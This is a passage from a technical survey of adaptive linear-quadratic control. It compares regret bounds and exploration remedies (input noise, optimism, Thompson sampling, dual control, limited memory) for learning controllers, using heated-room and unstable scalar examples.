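The difference is clearest for an unstable scalar system with a weak input. As b goes to zero, Simchowitz and Foster's bound also goes to zero, while Ziemann and Sandberg's goes to infinity. With a = 1.1 and Q = R = σ = 1, reducing b from 1 to 0.01 raises Ziemann and Sandberg's bound about 380-fold. At b = 0.01, the optimal gain is 19.1 and P is above 2,000, so even a small relative error in the gain greatly increases the control cost.

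In a stable system with a weak input, not knowing the system adds little regret per step because the best input is small anyway. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues later used Ziemann and Sandberg's bound to show that such features of a system can have an exponential effect on regret in many reasonable classes of systems.

### Noisy or missing sensors

All these bounds assume that the controller can measure the state exactly. Ziemann and Sandberg extend the square-root bound to a class of systems in which it cannot. The simplest example is like a building with two rooms and a heating system that affects both equally. Outside air also affects the first room, which has no thermometer. The second room is insulated from the outside and has a noisy thermometer. Another noisy thermometer measures the outside temperature. The controller knows everything except the strength of the heating.

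Let z be the controller's best estimate of the outside temperature's deviation. If an input u changes both rooms by bu, the controller should minimise (z + bu)² + (bu)² + λu², where λ is the price of effort. The best input is

u = -bz/(2b² + λ).

Estimating z doesn't require knowing b, because the heating doesn't affect the outside air. Ziemann and Sandberg chose this structure to separate estimating the state from learning the gain, which are usually entangled.

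If b = 0, the best input is zero, so the thermometer readings in the second room provide no information about b. If the building has two heating systems of unknown strength, the optimal policy is uninformative whatever their strengths, as in the room with two heaters. In both cases, every learner has regret of at least order √T on some building with nearly the same parameters.

The second room's thermometer is the controller's only source of information about b, so the lower bound grows without limit as that thermometer's signal weakens relative to its noise. An experiment of a given size still worsens control by the same amount but reveals less about b. If b were known, the best controller would perform just as well with the weaker signal, since it uses only the outside thermometer.

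It is unclear how far this result extends. The building example proves that noise in every sensor is not enough to guarantee logarithmic regret, but it doesn't rule out such a rate for systems that meet the assumptions of Lale and colleagues, who had earlier proved a polylogarithmic rate for partly observed systems. They assumed that the measurements eventually reveal every part of the state, whereas no measurement in the building depends on the temperature of the first room. They also compared their learner with the best controller among those that produce sufficiently informative data, and Ziemann and Sandberg point out that the optimal controller may not be one of them.

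## How can the failure be prevented, and what does prevention cost?

A greedy controller gets stuck because it uses its model to choose inputs, and the resulting data never reveal the model's errors. Most remedies vary the inputs by adding noise or experiments, or by changing how the controller chooses its model. One remedy keeps the greedy rule for choosing inputs but limits how much past data the estimator uses.

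A simple test uses two heaters, each of true strength 1, with the second heater's strength estimated as zero. In the episodic room, the greedy controller loses 0.31 per episode. In the discrete-time system with a = 1.1, its average cost is 1.77σ² per step instead of 1.45σ², an excess of about 324,000σ² over a million steps.

### Adding noise to the input

The simplest remedy is for the controller to add random noise v to its input, applying u = -Kx + v, where K is the greedy gain. The input is then no longer a fixed multiple of the state, so the prediction errors of a self-confirming model such as (0.8, 0.6) vary with v, and least squares can correct the estimate. In the two-heater system, the noise switches the second heater on, so the normal equation for that heater is no longer 0 = 0.

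Suppose the noise has constant variance s² over a run of T steps, and set all constants to one. The noise raises the control cost by about s² per step, or Ts² in total. It also adds s² per step to the information about the hidden parameters, which reduces the squared error of their estimates to about 1/(Ts²). That error raises the control cost by about 1/s² over the run. The best variance is s² = 1/√T, which minimizes the sum Ts² + 1/s² and makes each term equal to √T.

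A controller that doesn't know T in advance can let the noise variance fall like t^(-1/2). The noise and the estimation error then each add about 1/√t to the cost at step t, for a total of order √T. Mania and colleagues use this argument to show that noisy greedy control achieves the best possible worst-case rate, apart from logarithmic factors. Earlier, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Adaptive Control of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, let the variance fall more slowly, like t^(-1/3), and obtained a regret of order T^(2/3). Their controller guards against model errors, and the bound on its excess cost is proportional to the error instead of its square. If the noise has standard deviation s, the bound on the total cost of error is then of order √T/s, so the controller needs more noise.

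These figures are for the two-heater system with a = 1.1, assuming that σ = 1 and the controller knows a. Noise of variance s² in the second heater adds 2.45s² to regret per step. Near the truth, the hidden error means that the controller overestimates one heater's effect by δ and underestimates the other's by the same amount, which adds about 0.36δ² per step. The best noise variance of the form c/√t has c = 0.27. Regret is then about 2.7√T, or 2,700 after a million steps, compared with about 120 times as much for the stuck controller.

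Better-aimed noise would reduce regret to about 1.2√T. The controller would raise one heater's power and lower the other's by the same amount, which changes the temperature only if their strengths differ. However, it can aim the noise this way only once it roughly knows both strengths.

The noise level matters a great deal in practice. Wang and Janson add noise of variance τ²(log t)^α/√t to every input, with α above 3/2, and prove that regret approaches

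2τ² tr(R + B'PB) √T (log T)^α,

where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. In the two-heater system the trace is 4.9. With τ = 1 and α close to 3/2, the formula gives about 500,000 after a million steps, which is more than the stuck controller loses. With τ = 0.1 it gives about 5,000. According to the formula, less noise is always better, because the logarithmic factor eventually makes the cost of estimation error negligible. In a finite run, too little noise would leave the estimates poor.

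In *Input Perturbations for Adaptive Control and Learning* (2018), Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis prove a bound of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, that holds with high probability at all times after an initial period. Their controller updates its gain only at the end of epochs that grow geometrically. With the growth factor of 1.2 used in their simulations, it would solve the Riccati equation only about 76 times in a million steps. Any bounded noise that moves all the inputs independently enough can replace Gaussian noise, so the designer can keep the noise within the actuators' limits.

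### Why the noise cannot fade faster

If the variance of the exploration noise fell like 1/t, the noise would directly add only about log T to the regret. But it would also provide only about log T of information, so regret would grow roughly like T/log T. *Logarithmic Regret in Adaptive Control of Noisy Linear Quadratic Regulator Systems* (Akbari, Gharesifard and Linder, 2022) avoids this by giving the controller outside information. After a warm-up, the controller alternates between estimating the system and acting greedily. Before each greedy phase, it receives a hint that moves its estimate of B closer to the truth, then re-estimates A. The expected regret grows only like log² T.

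The hints have to improve quickly enough that the error in B falls to a quarter by the time the run is four times as long. Ordinary measurements of B would need 16 times as much data to reduce the error that much, so the scheme is realistic mainly where engineers can calibrate the actuators separately. One rough test-bench measurement of the second heater would be enough to get it into use, but not to achieve the logarithmic bound.

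### Experiments at chosen times

The controller can also concentrate its experiments in a few steps. A thousand probes of unit size, spread over a million steps, provide about as much information and add about as much to the control cost as noise of variance 0.001 at every step. Probing at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on gives a thousand probes in a million steps. Concentrating the experiments lets an operator schedule them for times when a disturbance does little harm, but each disturbance is larger.

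Lai and Wei (1987) needed far fewer probes in *Asymptotically efficient self-tuning regulators* because they studied minimum variance control, where the controller can learn the right gain from data collected under good control. Occasional probing is therefore only a safeguard, and regret can grow logarithmically. If the input is penalized, probing this rarely would usually provide too little information.

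Szpruch and colleagues separate experiments from control. In an exploration episode, the controller ignores its model and applies a fixed sequence of constant inputs. The inputs must be linearly independent, so that no combination of them stays at zero. The controller then re-estimates the system and acts greedily for some episodes. They prefer this to adding Gaussian noise because limits on the inputs may rule out some noisy values.

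In the room with two heaters, an exploration episode might run only the first heater at -1 for the first half and only the second at -1 for the second half. Starting from x(0) = 1, this episode has an expected cost of 2, compared with 0.88 under optimal control. If the controller follows the nth exploration episode with n greedy episodes, it explores in 44 of the first thousand episodes. Exploration adds about 50 to the cost, and errors in the greedy episodes add a little over 20. Together they add about 70, compared with 310 for the stuck controller.

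The general bound on regret after N episodes is of order √N ln N. It holds from any initial estimate, as long as the true parameters lie in a known bounded set. If the cost function has kinks, the available bound on the loss is in general proportional to the estimation error instead of its square, and the regret bound rises to order N^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

Den Boer and Zwart propose a rule for sellers, controlled variance pricing, that forces an experiment only when greedy prices have varied too little. The required distance from the average past price shrinks over time. Take the seller who charged 4 once and then stayed at 8. If the sum of squared deviations from the average price must be at least 2√t after t weeks, he can stay at 8 for about 60 weeks. He must then charge about 7.6 or less, and he gradually discovers that demand responds to price. The bound on regret grows only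 slightly faster than √T. A similar rule would force the controller to switch on the second heater, whose average power is zero.

### Preferring models with low costs

Because surviving false models never predict an optimal cost below the true one, a slight preference for models with low optimal cost is enough to remove the harmful ones. Kumar and Becker (1982), in *A New Family of Optimal Adaptive Controllers for Markov Chains*, introduced this method, known as cost-biased estimation, for systems with finitely many states. Campi and Kumar adapted it to linear-quadratic control. Their estimator chooses A and B to minimise

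(sum of squared prediction errors) + μ(t) J(A, B),

where J(A, B) is the optimal average cost under the model.

The weight μ(t) on the bias must grow, but more slowly than t. A model that is too optimistic makes wrong predictions under its own control, so its sum of squared errors exceeds the true model's by an amount proportional to t, which eventually outweighs the bias. A self-confirming model predicts as well as the true model, so any advantage it has in squared error stops growing, and the bias eventually rules it out. If infinitely many models are possible, the best-fitting model's sum of squared errors can fall below the true model's by an amount that grows like log t, so μ(t) must grow faster than log t.

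In the earlier example, the controller had only two candidate models, the true one (1, 1) and the false one (0.8, 0.6), and it started at x = 1 with the correct gain. If noise carries the next state to 1, the false model's squared error is 0.056 lower than the true model's. With σ = 1, the false model's optimal cost is 0.049 higher, so adding the optimal cost to the squared error with any weight above about 1.2 makes the controller select the true model again.

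While the second heater is off, all values of b2 fit the data equally well, so the estimate depends only on the bias. A stronger heater lowers the optimal cost whether b2 is positive or negative. The estimator therefore moves its estimate of b2 to the edge of the allowed range, say to 2 or -2, and the controller switches the heater on. The new data then show that the estimate is exaggerated. If the estimate has the wrong sign, the controller pushes the temperature the wrong way until the estimator corrects it.

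Campi and Kumar prove that the long-run average cost reaches its optimum when the true system lies in a known bounded set, but their result gives little information about the losses along the way, called regret. Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári (2011), in *Regret bounds for the adaptive control of linear quadratic systems*, proved a regret bound of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Their controller keeps a confidence set, which contains the true model with high probability, and acts as if the true model were the one in that set with the lowest optimal cost. If the set does contain the true model, the chosen model's optimal cost is no higher than the true optimum. Either the controller achieves that cost and has no regret, or its predictions fail and the new data shrink the set.

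The early proofs assumed that the closed loop shrinks every deviation at every step, which is restrictive because many stable systems enlarge some deviations at first. Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis (2017) remove this assumption in *Optimism-Based Adaptive Regulation of Linear-Quadratic Systems*. Their proof assumes only that some feedback can stabilise the system and that extreme noise values are not too common.

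The main difficulty is computing the most optimistic model. The optimal cost can have several local minima over the set of candidate models, and Mania and colleagues note that no efficient algorithm for this search is known. Later methods replace it with a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem that is easier to solve, or with an iterative search.

### A bonus for uncertainty

*Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* makes the controller optimistic by changing the cost instead of the model. Let z be the state and input stacked into one vector, and let V be λI plus the sum of zz' over all past steps. V is large in directions where the controller has much data. The algorithm keeps the least-squares estimate but replaces the cost of a step with

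x'Qx + u'Ru - g z'V^(-1)z.

The last term is a bonus for moving in directions with little data, and g controls its size. If g is large enough, then with high probability the modified cost under the estimated model is no higher than the true cost. In most cases the controller still only has to solve a Riccati equation. It updates its gain when the determinant of V has doubled and a minimum time has passed. Its regret is of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Under a fixed gain, the bonus is largest for inputs off the line u = -Kx, and those inputs would reveal the error in a self-confirming model.

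This method can fail to turn on the second heater. While that heater is off, V contains no terms linking it to the state or the other heater, so the bonus only lowers the penalty on running it, say from 1 to 0.05. If the estimate of b2 is 0.01, the controller then runs the heater about 20 times as hard as it would without the bonus. But if the estimate is exactly zero, the heater stays off, because the controller predicts no benefit to offset even the smaller penalty.

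A bonus larger than the price would make running the heater worthwhile. The modified cost could then fall without limit, so the algorithm needs a fallback, which it can solve as a semidefinite program. However, the regret theorem doesn't cover this initial estimate. It requires an estimate close enough to the truth that a certain limit on the bonus stays below the smallest cost weight, which is 1 here. With an error of 1 in b2, that limit is above 10.

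### Sampling a model from the posterior

A Bayesian controller can draw a model at random from its current belief, act as if it were true, and draw again after a while. This method is called posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling after William Thompson's 1933 paper. If the belief about b2 has mean zero and standard deviation 1, a random draw is almost never zero and has a 92 per cent chance of being more than 0.1 away from zero, so the controller tries the heater immediately.

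Posterior sampling also keeps the controller from getting stuck on a self-confirming model. The posterior stays wide in the parameter directions that can't be identified under the current feedback, so successive samples differ in those directions and produce different gains. As the controller learns, the posterior narrows and exploration decreases without a preset schedule.

However, half of the draws have the wrong sign for b2, which can raise the expected cost. If the draw is (1, -1), the effects of the two heaters cancel, and an episode has an expected cost of 3.12, compared with 1.19 for the greedy controller. In the discrete-time system with a = 1.1, the same draw leaves the state without effective control, and deviations grow by 10 per cent per step until the next draw.

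*Improved Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Linear Quadratic Control Problems* (Abeille and Lazaric, 2018) proves a regret bound of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for systems with one state. *Thompson Sampling Achieves Õ(√T) Regret in Linear Quadratic Control* (Kargin et al., 2022) proves the same rate for larger systems without assuming a known stabilising gain. Its proof requires the controller to add noise to its inputs as well, so it doesn't show that sampling alone is enough.

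### Planning the experiments

Dual control, in Feldbaum's sense, would choose each input by weighing its immediate cost against the value of what the controller could learn from it. Suppose the controller knows that b1 = 1 and has the same belief about b2, with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Leaving the second heater off costs 1.19 per episode. If the controller knew b2 exactly, its cost would average 0.96 over that belief. Learning b2 is therefore worth at most 0.23 per remaining episode, or 23 with 100 episodes to go. An exact dual controller would leave the heater off in the last episode, when it could no longer use what it learned, but would experiment early in a long run.

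To plan exactly, the controller must find the best input for every possible state and belief. In the aircraft model with 12 states and 4 inputs, a Gaussian belief about A and B has 192 means, and its covariance takes another 136 numbers even in a convenient special case. With the 12 state variables, this makes 340 dimensions, and a grid with ten values per dimension would have 10^340 points.

Approximate methods plan only a few steps ahead or use a simplified prediction of how the belief will change. They can miss the most important experiment, as three of the four elaborate rules did in Bar-Shalom and Tse's two-step problem. The bonus for uncertainty is an even cruder approximation, because it rewards information regardless of how much the controller will gain from it.

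### Forgetting old data

Keskin and Zeevi propose a remedy that needs no deliberate experiments for their static model, y = θu + w, in which the estimates can converge to a value ζ where the input is zero. The controller holds each input constant for a window of periods, then estimates θ from that window alone. Weaker inputs get longer windows, so that the sum of squared inputs in each window reaches at least ν log t, where the designer chooses ν.

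With limited memory, old data no longer outweigh the weak new observations that the controller collects near ζ. The next estimate is θ plus noise with a standard deviation of at most σ/√(ν log t), no matter how close the previous estimate was to ζ. Keskin and Zeevi prove that the estimates eventually come within any desired distance of θ, with probability as close to one as desired. The method also tracks a parameter that drifts slowly away from ζ.

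In the example where 20 per cent of greedy runs got stuck, more than 95 per cent of 2,000 runs with limited memory ended within 5 per cent of the truth. Forgetting may explain little of this improvement, however, because the limited-memory controller started with more data. The greedy controller started with one observation, so its first estimate had a standard deviation of 3. The limited-memory controller started with 200 observations at an input of 1, which reduced the standard deviation to 0.21 and put the false value seven standard deviations from the truth. With the same start, a greedy controller would hardly ever have got stuck either.

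Escaping from a weak input can also take a very long time. With the value ν = 250 from the simulations, an input of 0.01 would require a window of about 44 million periods. No window is long enough if the input is exactly zero, as it is for the second heater, whose estimate stays at zero however much the controller forgets.

The method is also hard to extend to systems in which both a and b are unknown. Data from a window with a fixed gain K reveal only a - bK, and discarding older data from other gains would make it harder to estimate a and b separately.

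### Choosing a remedy

The table compares the remedies. The bounds on regret leave out logarithmic factors except where they determine the rate.

| remedy | regret | computation | what the designer supplies | risk on a real plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| input noise | √T | one Riccati equation per update | a stabilising gain and a noise level | constant small disturbances |
| exploration episodes | √N over N episodes | one control problem per update | bounds on the parameters | large disturbances at known times |
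| hints about B | log² T | one Riccati equation per update | a stabilising gain and ever better measurements | little after the warm-up |
| optimism over a confidence set | √T | a hard search | bounds on the parameters and noise | relying on exaggerated effects |
| bonus for uncertainty | √T | usually one Riccati equation per update | a good initial estimate | inputs that disturb the plant where data are scarce |
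| posterior sampling | √T, with added noise for larger systems | one Riccati equation per draw | a prior | a bad draw can destabilise the system |
| exact dual control | lowest expected value under its prior | rarely possible | a prior | large early experiments |
| limited memory | no bound, but the estimates converge | very little | a model with one unknown parameter | very long periods at a poor input |

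Simulations so far do not clearly favour one method. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* compares five tuned controllers on an aircraft's pitch angle and on a drone, with 40 noise sequences of 200 steps each. The controller with the bonus had the lowest median regret in both cases, but all five performed similarly, and the runs are too short to give much evidence about how fast regret grows. The two optimistic methods without a bonus took about ten times as long per update as the others.

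Faradonbeh and colleagues looked at the worst of 100 runs on a system with three states and three inputs, and found that greedy control with input noise had much smaller fluctuations than posterior sampling or a method that adds a random matrix to the estimates. Both alternatives can draw a poor model and keep its gain for a whole epoch, whereas input noise changes at every step and does not affect the gain.

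An unstable plant needs protection before any of these methods has learned much. Wang and Janson's controller returns to a known stabilising gain whenever the state or the estimated gain exceeds a limit. They prove that this happens only finitely often, and their experiments suggest that the limit on the state matters more than the one on the gain. Mania and colleagues note that greedy control needs much more accurate estimates than a robust controller to guarantee stability, but performs better once it has them. This is a reason to start with a robust controller and switch to noisy greedy control when the estimates are good enough.
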